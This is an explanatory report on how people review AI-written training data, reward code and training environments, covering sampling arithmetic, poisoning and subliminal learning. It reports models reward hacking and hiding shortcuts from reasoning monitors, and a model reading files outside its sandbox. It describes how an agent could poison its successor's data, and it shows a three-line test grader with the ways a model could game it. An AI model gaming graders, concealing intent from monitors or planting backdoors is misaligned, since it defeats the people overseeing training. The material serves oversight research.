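# Human review of AI-written training data and training code

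## What AI systems write in the training process, and how much people can read

Training a large language model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until it produces the kind of text its developers want. This takes an enormous amount of written material, including documents to learn from, examples of good answers, judgements of bad ones, and a great deal of software. People used to write nearly all of it. AI systems now write a large part, so each generation of models partly makes the next. Human reviewers check this AI-written material for problems, ideally before it shapes a model and otherwise soon afterwards. How well this works depends on what the reviewers do and, to a large degree, on how much they have time to read.

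### One training run from start to finish

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes a vast body of text and adjusts itself to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Much of the text comes from the web, but developers add synthetic data, meaning text, dialogues or problems that another AI model has generated or rewritten. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among its training sources in the system card (the test report that accompanies a release) for its September 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. AI also does some of the filtering. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, counts both the generation and the filtering of pretraining data among the jobs that leading companies have nearly handed over to AI. If a rewriting model repeats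 a false claim across thousands of documents, the new model will tend to repeat it too, and engineers can't delete the claim as they would a line of code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that removing a flaw from a trained model means retraining it, and that developers may never detect the flaw.

Fine-tuning comes next and uses a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good answer. An AI can write both the requests and the answers. The new model learns to imitate the answers, including their tone, and each example has more influence because there are fewer of them. If the AI that writes the answers habitually claims to have checked a result when it has not, the new model will probably learn to do the same.

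Next, people or models judge which of the model's own answers are better. Anthropic still pays crowd workers to choose between answers, but a model can also do this, usually by following a written list of criteria (a rubric). Any bias in the judge then passes into the model being trained. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. A transcript is the stored record of what an AI agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) was told, wrote and did in one session. A judge with this bias would be a poor choice for catching faults that it shares with its successor.

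In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The score comes from reward code, which can be an ordinary program, such as one that runs tests on the model's software, or another model with instructions. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the company Prime Intellect, describes a design that combines several weighted scores, such as one from a program that checks an answer's format and one from a model that judges the answer. Faults in reward code are worse than faults in a document because the model's repeated attempts tend to uncover them. If the tests accept an empty file, the model will eventually submit one and get full marks, and training will then reinforce that behavior.

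Reward code is part of a training environment, which consists of a task, its tools and its grader. Published methods now describe in some detail how AI can build these environments. In *AutoForge* (2025), a language model reads the documentation of some software tools, lays out the data they act on, and writes Python code that imitates them. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), one model rewrites the instruction, supporting files, reference solution, tests and software container together, and a task enters training only if the reference solution earns full reward under those tests. This check shows that the solution and the tests agree, but because the same model wrote both, a task would still pass if the model misread it the same way in each. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a longer process for the Chinese company Xiaomi's model, in which one agent plans the environment, another reviews it for inconsistent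 names, figures and dates, and rounds of repair follow. This process produces thousands of environments.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks in imitation websites generated by a language model. Three rounds of automated checking and repair cut the defects by about two thirds and raised the figure to 90.7%. Models trained on the unrepaired environments learned poorly because the environments caused many of their failures. Those defects showed up as poor performance, but others can look like success. Some of Anthropic's computer-use environments for Mythos 5.1 accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and related cheating then appeared in environments that the model had never trained on.

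AI now writes three quarters or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to company figures collected by Bodkin and colleagues. Some of that code is training infrastructure, the software that prepares data, runs training jobs and records the results. A bug in this software can spoil material that was sound when a person read it. For example, it could attach scores to the wrong answers, which reading the answers would not reveal.

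These faults are all accidental. Pistillo and colleagues also worry about deliberate faults, in which an AI agent with its own aims poisons the data or the reward so that its successor shares those aims. The difference matters for review because a saboteur has a reason to keep faults rare and well hidden, unlike an agent that makes them by accident.

### What reviewers do

Meaningful review here means inspection by a person who understands the item, has time to find a fault in it, and can stop or change it. Nominal oversight is formal approval that would rarely catch or change anything. An engineer who clicks "approve" on a grading program after reading only its title exercises nominal oversight, however senior the engineer. Citing a 1997 paper on organisations by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, Pistillo and colleagues connect this to people's tendency to ratify options that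 others have prepared for their approval. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless, which is slightly too strong, because they also cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more carefully. Having to sign off may make reviewers more careful, but it will not help them find faults they could not have recognised.

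"Review" can refer to several practices, ranging from full inspection to signing off without reading. Reading everything closely is the only one that leaves nothing out. Skimming covers all the text with less understanding, so it will catch garbled text but mostly miss a plausible wrong number in a well-formed sentence. In sampling-based review, people read a random or targeted subset closely and infer the state of the whole. In escalation review, people read only what an automated system has flagged, so they can't catch a larger share of the faults than the system flags. If the system flags 80% of the faults and the readers recognise 80% of those, they catch 64% of all faults and have no way of knowing about the 20% that were never flagged.

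The remaining practice is to test the finished model without reviewing the training material. This measures what people ultimately care about, the model's behaviour. But a bad result does not show which document or grader caused it, and by then the money for training has been spent. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Anthropic used most of these practices together on Mythos 5.1: experts read hundreds of transcripts sampled in various ways, models reviewed many more, and the company screened training episodes for cheating. Even so, it was an outside partner who noticed the new model reading files outside its sandbox, the closed-off area where it was supposed to work. Anthropic concedes that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of test investigations, and treats this as a permanent limit of behavioural testing.

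### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to track the use of AI in AI research and development, defines three terms that apply to the wider problem. Someone has oversight of the research and development process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want. Both understanding and control are necessary, so a manager who can halt a training run but doesn't know when to has no oversight of it. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve oversight, and it includes expertise as well as resources such as staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets.

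A company may achieve less oversight than it has the capacity for. It may have the experts and the tools but choose not to use them because review is slow and costs money, and the gap then widens even though capacity has not changed.

Automation can affect both the need for oversight and the capacity to provide it. The need rises when agents produce more code, data and experiments per day than people did, when they make more mistakes than people, or when faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Capacity falls if companies employ fewer researchers, or if those who remain lose the close knowledge of a codebase that comes from working in it. There is some experimental support for this loss of knowledge. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which using AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library impaired developers' conceptual understanding,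 code reading and debugging, and on average did not make them much faster.

Chan and colleagues also describe ways AI could make oversight easier. They note that agents leave far more records than human colleagues do, including logs and written reasoning, and that software can be monitored continuously, which employees would not tolerate. AI could also supply better checking tools, make fewer errors, or free researchers from routine coding to spend more time on review. A footnote adds that researchers may instead use the time saved to make models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight again. The paper compares the hopeful case to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software without inspecting the machine instructions. This comparison is somewhat generous to AI, because a compiler translates by fixed rules that engineers have tested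 for decades, while a model asked to write a grader does not. Chan and colleagues do not claim to know whether AI will make oversight easier or harder overall, and much of their paper proposes measurements that would help to answer that question.

### How much a person can read

One part of the gap can be estimated on the back of an envelope. If reviewers read everything they can, the share of the material they get through is

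$$\text{share readable} = \frac{\text{number of reviewers} \times \text{reading rate}}{\text{volume}}$$

where the reading rate is what one reviewer reads in some period and the volume is what the reviewers have to get through in that period.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had settled a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The successful group ran on the order of 10,000 agents at once and wrote about 130 billion tokens in about 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues equate this to roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading for one person. Their estimate can be reproduced from two published figures. OpenAI's *Key concepts*, a page of its developer documentation, puts one token at about 0.75 English words, which makes 97.5 billion words. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) pooled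 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading the text would take about 410 million minutes, or 6.8 million hours. That is 3,500 years at 1,950 working hours a year, or 4,500 years at about 1,520.

By the same formula, someone who reads for 1,800 hours a year covers 25.7 million words. A hundred such people would cover 2.57 billion words in a year, or 2.6% of what the agents wrote in a run of less than four days. Keeping pace with the agents would have taken about 77,600 people, nearly eight per agent, reading without sleep for 88 hours.

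Skimming would still take far too long. Brysbaert reports an older theory, by the psychologist Ronald Carver, that put skimming at 450 words a minute and scanning for particular words at 650. Brysbaert found no evidence for separate reading speeds beyond the difference between reading and scanning. Even at the scanning rate, the 130 billion tokens would take nearly 1,300 years at 1,950 hours a year. According to a review he cites, severe loss of understanding is unavoidable above 1,000 words a minute.

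In one respect, the figure exaggerates the difficulty. Nobody had to read 130 billion tokens to trust the result, because OpenAI's system also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That took a further 17 hours. But most training material has no equivalent of Lean. A program can confirm that a synthetic dialogue is in English and contains no banned words, but deciding whether it sets a good example takes judgement. The reading rate is also optimistic, since it describes ordinary prose. Carver's figure for reading in order to learn was 200 words a minute, and a person checking whether a grading program can be fooled will stop, go back and try things out.

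### How much a sample can show

Sampling changes the arithmetic completely, because the number of items a reviewer needs hardly depends on the size of the collection. Let $f$ be the fraction of items with a fault. One randomly chosen item is clean with probability $1-f$, and $n$ of them are all clean with probability $(1-f)^n$. For a probability $P$ of seeing at least one fault, the reviewer therefore needs

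$$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

If 1% of items are faulty, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty item ($\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 \approx 298.1$, rounded up). If each item is a thousand words long, one person can read the sample in about 21 hours. The same sample size is enough for a collection of a hundred thousand documents or a hundred billion.

The result depends on three assumptions that training material can easily violate. First, the sample must be random, so the result doesn't hold for a reviewer who reads the first 299 items or the ones that look interesting. Second, faults must be independent from one draw to the next. A reviewer who takes a hundred tasks from each of three environments, each built by a single agent in a single session, has something closer to three independent observations than three hundred. Third, the reviewer must recognise every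 fault they read. A reviewer who spots only half of them needs to read 598 items, and one who spots a fifth needs to read about 1,500.

Rare faults are the bigger obstacle. Detecting a fault that affects one item in a thousand takes a sample of 2,995, and one that affects one in ten thousand takes nearly 30,000. Anthropic's monitoring of Fable 5.1 in use inside the company found the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, so a reader of a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts would almost certainly have seen no examples. A reviewer who finds no faults in 299 items can reasonably conclude that the fault rate is below about 1%, but in a collection of ten million documents that could still leave about 100,000 faulty ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on the fault. A scattering of clumsy sentences will do little harm, but a single grader that rewards cheating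 may run many thousands of times, which is a reason to sample graders far more heavily than prose.

### Too much to read and too hard to judge

Researchers worried about human supervision of AI well before agents wrote at this rate, but most had a problem other than volume in mind. Bodkin and colleagues trace the term "scalable oversight" to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who meant the problem of using limited human oversight effectively in training. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Under the later definition, each item is hard to judge on its own, and even a reviewer with unlimited time could not tell a good proof or research plan from a subtly bad one.

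Even when each item is easy to review, there can be too many for people to check. A competent programmer can judge a ten-line grading function, but not a million of them. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to such quantities. They seem right that volume is the earlier problem for most of the documents, graders and environments described above, which a specialist could follow with enough time. This is less obviously true of research results, where AI now produces billions of tokens of new mathematics and both problems can occur at once.

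More reviewers, better sampling and fewer items all help with volume, but they don't help a reader who cannot recognise the fault, because the sample-size formula then gives no useful number. Volume can also make faults harder to recognise. An engineer who could work through a reward function in an hour may be unable to do so in the ninety seconds that a long queue allows, and the approval looks the same in either case.

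## Synthetic training text: corpora too large to read

The volume problem is most extreme in pretraining text, because developers now generate synthetic documents by the billion.

### From billions of tokens to trillions

The first serious attempts to pretrain on synthetic text date from 2023. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026), a research scientist at the chip company NVIDIA, begins the history with Microsoft's phi-1, a small model that learned to program from about 7 billion tokens of textbook-style material. Tramel counts all 7 billion as synthetic, which is probably too high because phi-1 was also trained on filtered web text. Phi-4 followed in 2024 with about 400 billion synthetic tokens, about 40% of its training data.

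For these models, a strong AI wrote mostly from scratch, on topics that the developers supplied. This is hard to scale, because someone has to list everything a model should know and large models are expensive to run. Rephrasing avoids both problems by having a model rewrite existing web pages, for example as questions and answers. The web supplies the topics, and the rewriting model can be small. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports that output quality rose as the rewriting model grew from 1 to 3 billion parameters and hardly improved after that. According to Tramel, rephrasing gave NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC corpus 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, and BeyondWeb extended the method to "trillions".

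Reports from 2026 give even larger figures. For the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pool of about 4.4 trillion generated tokens, which supplied about 13% of the smaller model's training mix. Some reports don't give a separate figure for synthetic text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), for example, reports that filtered and synthetic web text together made up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining.

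One developer's synthetic text can also be used to train another developer's model. NVIDIA publishes much of its training data, a mixture of human and synthetic text, and this data makes up about 70% of the 12.5-trillion-token training corpus in *Motif 3* (2026).

At the reading speed used in the previous section, a hundred full-time readers could have read phi-1's 7 billion tokens in about two years. They would need about 2,300 years to read the text generated for Trinity Large, though this estimate is rough because some of that text is code or isn't in English.

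### How a pipeline produces a document

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, describes in unusual detail a pipeline that translates English documents into 22 Indian languages. The pipeline has produced 2.83 trillion tokens in 2.44 billion documents.

The engineers first chose seeds, the existing documents that the generator would work from. They sampled 15 parts of an English collection in fixed proportions. For the twelve larger languages, they kept only documents short enough for the model to translate whole. About two fifths of the planned sample consisted of questions and answers that a model had already generated from web pages, so a large part of the corpus is one model's translation of another model's writing.

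Developers who start from the raw web need filters to find good seeds, but even automated filters can't examine every document closely. For *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex had a large model label several hundred thousand documents, then trained smaller classifiers on those labels to pick out factual pages. Running the best classifier over the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU hours, so Yandex first applied filters that need less compute and runs the best classifier on only about 5% of the corpus.

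The generator receives instructions, called the generation prompt, with each seed. The Indic prompt includes instructions to preserve facts, names and the order of the document, and to leave code, formulas and web addresses unchanged. Rephrasing prompts allow bigger changes. In one of Yandex's examples, two sentences about Peter the Great founding Saint Petersburg in 1703 become a speech by a tour guide on a riverboat. A reviewer has to check the date and decide whether the invented guide does any harm.

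In the Indic pipeline, Gemma-4-31B, the Google model that also translates into the twelve larger languages, then acts as a judge, comparing each translation with its source and scoring it out of 100. Translations that score at least 75 go into the corpus. The rest go back to the model for rewriting with the judge's comments, and the pipeline discards any that still score below 75. Rewriting supplied 64 billion of the 180 billion Kannada tokens in the release but only 7 billion of the 149 billion Hindi tokens, so first attempts were presumably much weaker in some languages than in others.

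The same model translates the text and judges the translations, so its judgments may be biased towards its own output, as NVIDIA and AI4Bharat acknowledge. They tested the judge by planting errors in translations, such as changed numbers, reversed meanings and missing passages. It was worst at detecting omissions and leftover English. A human reader would easily notice leftover English but would miss an omission without the original to compare.

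Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, mostly by comparing wording, but rephrasing deliberately produces several differently worded versions of the same page. A false claim on the original page can survive in all of them.

Finally, people review some of the output. The first human review of the Indic corpus covered 92 Hindi documents. Later reviews found leftover English words and inconsistent technical terms, and helped the engineers improve their prompts. The release contains about 172 million Hindi documents in the native script. Even if the 92 had been a random sample of those and had contained no faults, reviewers could have concluded only that the fault rate was probably below about 3%, and 3% of the Hindi documents is more than 5 million. For the ten smaller languages, the engineers have not yet established how well the judge's scores agree with those of native speakers. *Nemotron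 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the models that used some of this data, says that sampled human review "does not cover every document".

People checked the test questions much more carefully than the training text. Native speakers validated the translated benchmarks in the Indic project. For its medical and legal tests, Yandex had a second expert answer every question without seeing the first expert's answer, and a third expert settle disagreements. This led to corrections in about 20% of cases. Since even short questions that a specialist had written to have one clear answer needed this many corrections, a single reader skimming a synthetic medical article will probably miss a fair number of errors.

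A person can read some parts of such a pipeline in full, including the prompts, the scoring criteria, the code that applies the cut-off of 75, and the fixed table that converts Manipuri text from one script to another. Reading all of these would probably take an engineer a few days. A classifier or judge model consists of millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way, so people have to test it on examples, as the engineers did with planted errors. People can read individual seeds and finished documents, but at this scale they can only check a sample.

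### How practitioners check synthetic data

Company reports describe pipelines at their most orderly. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) gives a view from inside, based on interviews with 29 people from 14 organisations in the United States between May and August 2024. Nineteen were practitioners who built generative AI models or products, and ten were experts in responsible AI. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered synthetic data for both training and testing models.

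Participants most often checked the data by looking at some examples, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One practitioner inspected examples every few weeks and often found that the model had not followed its prompt. Another generated a dataset and scrolled through it to see whether it made sense. Participants admitted that members of the same team applied different standards. A few had doctors or other specialists examine small samples, or trained a model on a little of the data to see what happened. One team kept outputs for which the generating model's stated confidence was over 90%, and the practitioner who described this noted that the logic was circular.

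Eyeballing the outputs catches some faults. One practitioner wanted prompts reflecting a range of cultural identities and found that all the responses were about tacos, because a single example in the pipeline mentioned Mexican food. A fault that affects every output is obvious within minutes, and its cause may be a line of text that someone can delete.

Time was the main obstacle. Participants described checking as a bottleneck, and their companies prioritized generating data. "Honestly, people just don't want to do [the validation] right now," said one, citing the urgency of everything else. These teams had more capacity for oversight, as the previous section uses the term, than they used. The sample is small, entirely American and more than two years old, so it can't show how common each practice is today. Kapania and colleagues, who all worked at a large technology company at the time,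 recruited partly through their own professional networks. Still, the 92 Hindi documents suggest that checking by eye has not kept pace with the growth of the corpora.

### Faults too rare to sample

The sample-size formula in the previous section depends on the *fraction* of faulty items. For some faults the *number* matters instead, which makes a bigger collection harder to check.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied one such fault in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They tested how many malicious documents it takes to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million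 to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training text.

One hundred poisoned documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. In smaller experiments with a different backdoor, and in others on fine-tuning, the absolute number of documents also mattered most.

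If $k$ documents out of $N$ are malicious, the faulty fraction is $k/N$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them, the sample-size formula reduces to approximately

$$n \approx \frac{3N}{k}$$

With $k = 250$, a reviewer has to read about 1.2% of the collection, whatever its size. For 100 million documents, that is about 1.2 million random reads, which would take one person about 47 years if each document is a thousand words long. A collection as large as the Indic corpus would require about 29 million reads.

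Anthropic describes the backdoors in this experiment as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviours, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not test how many would get past a pipeline's filters or keep their effect after rephrasing. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The 250 documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas 250 unrelated mistakes in a corpus of billions would probably have no measurable effect. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to check the general quality of a corpus, but a very poor defence against someone who has planted something in it.

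### Traits that leave no visible trace

Training text may pass on faults that no reader can see in it. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they tested it. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with, say, cats, and then have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no mention of cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The student sometimes names the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

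*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found the same effect with paraphrases, which are much closer than number sequences to what rephrasing pipelines produce. A teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary text, and strict filters removed any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning, so a reviewer who compared every paraphrase with its source would have found nothing wrong. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the animal, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. For eagles, the rises were 11.1 and 12.8 points.

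Later work extends the effect beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students picked up a backdoor, a better ability to count letters, and a tendency to hack when working as agents, though the results were sensitive to the exact setup. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences passed through all eight new fine-tuning tasks it tested. It also presents an automated method that detected and prevented the transfer without harming task performance. Software may therefore be able to detect patterns that a human reader can't, at least for traits like these.

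The effect seems to require that teacher and student start from the same pretrained weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested this with two unrelated open models, training a Qwen student on numbers from an OLMo teacher. The share of the student's answers naming the cat fell from 2.0% before training to 1.2% after. The share fell from 10.1% to 5.2% for dogs and from 8.4% to 2.6% for tigers, so no preference transferred. The proposed explanation is that the teacher's instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns the same shift. A model with different weights presumably does not represent the trait in the same way. Other experiments on transfer between different models have had mixed results, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*.

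Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is even when the models share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If so, training that adjusts all the weights should be much less susceptible. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't easily settle the question for the models on which Cloud and colleagues first found the effect.

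The shared-base condition makes the risk smaller for pretraining from scratch, where the new model starts from random numbers. It also seems unlikely to hold for the Indic corpus, because one of Google's models did most of the work and NVIDIA used the text to train its own. The condition is most likely to hold when a company fine-tunes a model on answers from another version of the same model, and in that case reading the answers more carefully would not help.

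### Alternatives to reading the text

Reviewers who can't read all the text, and might not see the fault in it if they did, could examine the model that generated it. There are only one or a few such models, and their prompts are short. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests this approach because tests of the generating model could reveal a trait that its output conceals. Developers could then use records of which model wrote each document to identify what to remove.

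But a developer has to know what to test for, and the usual measures of a model's ability are a poor guide. DatologyAI found that the quality of the generator did not predict the quality of its synthetic data. Tramel notes that the model with the lowest benchmark scores in that comparison produced the best text. Examining the generator also misses faults in the seeds, since a model that rephrases them accurately will repeat any false or planted claims they contain. A developer who downloads a corpus, as Motif did, relies on the care of whoever generated it.

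Reviewers can also sample where the risk is highest. Kapania and colleagues suggest deliberately checking unusual cases instead of relying on random samples. In the Indic pipeline, reviewers could start with translations that barely reached 75, or compare the longest documents with their sources to look for omissions, the judge's known weakness. They could also wait until the developers have chosen what to train on. NVIDIA used only 10 billion tokens of Indian-language text, human and synthetic combined, in the Indic training stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super, out of the trillions available.

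Targeting can greatly reduce the amount of reading. Suppose a reviewer can narrow 100 million documents down to the 1 million from the least trusted websites, and all 250 malicious documents are among them. The number of reads falls from 1.2 million to about 12,000, which one person could finish in under six months. But if the malicious documents came from a trusted website, those 12,000 reads would find none of them, and an attacker has good reason to use such a site. Reviewers would also still need a random sample to estimate the fault rate elsewhere. Targeting doesn't help with subliminal traits, because the reader would see nothing wrong even in a document that carried them.

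Developers can also train the model and test it, which sometimes reveals problems that no single document contains. Yandex generated long documents with questions that the model could answer from the text. Each example was presumably fine, but from all of them together the model learned to rely too heavily on whatever documents it was given. A reviewer reading the examples one at a time would have had little chance of predicting this. When Yandex added irrelevant documents to factual questions, scores fell by 30 to 40%. After Yandex added training examples with irrelevant material, the drop shrank to 10%.

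Such tests work when developers think to look for the behaviour. A backdoored model behaves normally until it meets its trigger, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor, as Souly and colleagues point out. Tests can also miss subliminal traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. Developers who know that a teacher has a certain bias might test the student for that bias, find little, and miss a related one.

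Developers often test data on smaller training runs to avoid wasting a full one. Small runs are useful for judging quality, although Yandex found that several gains from rephrasing disappeared at larger scale. But they can miss rare faults. A random 1% of the 100 million documents would include only two or three of the 250 malicious ones. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 malicious documents were too few to create a backdoor, so the trial model would almost certainly pass, while the full model could still acquire the backdoor.

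## Reward code and training environments: faults found after training

Reward code is much shorter than a training corpus, and each line has much more influence, so it is an obvious place to spend scarce review time. Even so, Google and Anthropic have both disclosed faults in how they scored models that affected training before they were fixed.

### How a score becomes a habit

Researchers call one attempt at a task an episode. When an episode ends, the reward code takes a record of it, such as the finished files or a test log, and returns a numerical score. In many current methods, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training software compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the model to make attempts like the above-average ones more likely. The software uses only the score, so a full score for cheating has the same effect as a full score for honest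 work.

Suppose a model cheats in one attempt out of a thousand, and each training step raises the odds of cheating by 5% because cheats outscore honest attempts. After $t$ steps the odds are

$$\text{odds of cheating} = \frac{1}{999} \times 1.05^{t}$$

Suppose a model cheats in 1 of every 1,000 attempts before training, and each training step raises the odds of cheating by 5%. The model then cheats half the time after 142 steps and 99% of the time after 236. The 5% is invented, and real training is less smooth, but the example shows why the timing of a review matters. Someone who reads 100 random attempts before the first step has about a 10% chance of seeing a cheat. After 142 steps, the first few attempts would probably reveal it, but by then the model has learned to cheat.

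### A three-line grader

Imagine a task in which the model must fix a bug in a program. The program comes with twelve tests, eleven of which already pass. A tool runs the tests and writes a log that ends with a summary such as "1 failed, 11 passed", and this grader reads the log:

```python
def score(log):
    last_line = log.strip().splitlines()[-1]
    return 1 if "passed" in last_line else 0
```

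Reward code that checks a test log for the word "passed" looks reasonable, but "1 failed, 11 passed" also contains that word, so a model that does nothing gets full marks. A reviewer who knows what the log looks like after a failure could spot this in a minute, but one who has only seen successful logs might well approve the code.

An engineer could fix the grader by also requiring that the word "failed" be absent, so that doing nothing scores zero. But if the model deletes the failing test, the log ends with "11 passed" and the score is 1. Marking the test to be skipped also works. If the log captures the program's output too, the model could print "12 passed" at the end.

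A reviewer can't find these problems by reading the repaired function. The reviewer has to check whether the model can edit the test files, how many tests there should be, and what else can write to the log. The answers are in the file permissions and the script that runs the tests, so the reviewer has to understand a good deal more than the short grader. A safer grader would restore the original tests, run them somewhere the model can't write, and check each result by name. Even then, the model could write a program that recognises the twelve test inputs and returns the expected answers without fixing anything.

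### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Reward hacking is developers' term for this kind of cheating, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Developers can discourage it by adding a penalty to the score, but the penalty is also reward code and can have faults. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

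Written reasoning is useful to reviewers because models often state their plans in it. OpenAI found that its reasoning models wrote phrases like "Let's hack" before subverting a task, and that another model could flag this. It also found that strong pressure on the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. If training penalizes reasoning that mentions shortcuts, a model can reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and the second may be easier to learn.

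According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), hacking-related wording in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong.

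If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Yet anyone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run after Google removed access to the reasoning, the hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

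The run was small and not part of any production model, so these figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon. Google later analysed the run to estimate the effects of training on reasoning. The passage Cheng quotes does not explain how or when Google noticed the fault, or whether a person or an AI wrote the code responsible. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

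### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, discloses a related fault. A technical error in some training environments allowed reward code to read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from environments for operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

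In a run of ten million episodes, 8% would be 800,000. Exposing the reasoning to the reward code matters more in some of these episodes than in others. A program that only runs tests would give the same score whatever the reasoning contained. But in some cases the reward code included preference models, which predict which answer people would favour. Such a model could give an attempt a lower score because its reasoning read badly, and training would then discourage that kind of reasoning.

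Anthropic does not know whether the fault significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the fault affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a side task unnoticed, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also much more capable in general, so the fault may not have caused the increase.

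Effects of this kind can also persist in later models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Correcting the reward code does not remove habits that are already in those transcripts.

When Anthropic described the error, it did not say who or what wrote the faulty code, and it redacted part of the surrounding text to protect intellectual property. Neither this case nor Google's is therefore a known failure of AI-written code, but both show that companies can miss faults in reward code, whoever writes it.

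### How much review would have found it

The Anthropic fault seems to have been easy to find. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that auditing 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward code would probably have caught it. ("CoT" means chain of thought, or written reasoning.) The sampling formula from the first section supports this. With 8% of episodes affected, a random sample of 36 inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one affected input, and a sample of 100 has about a one in 4,000 chance of including none.

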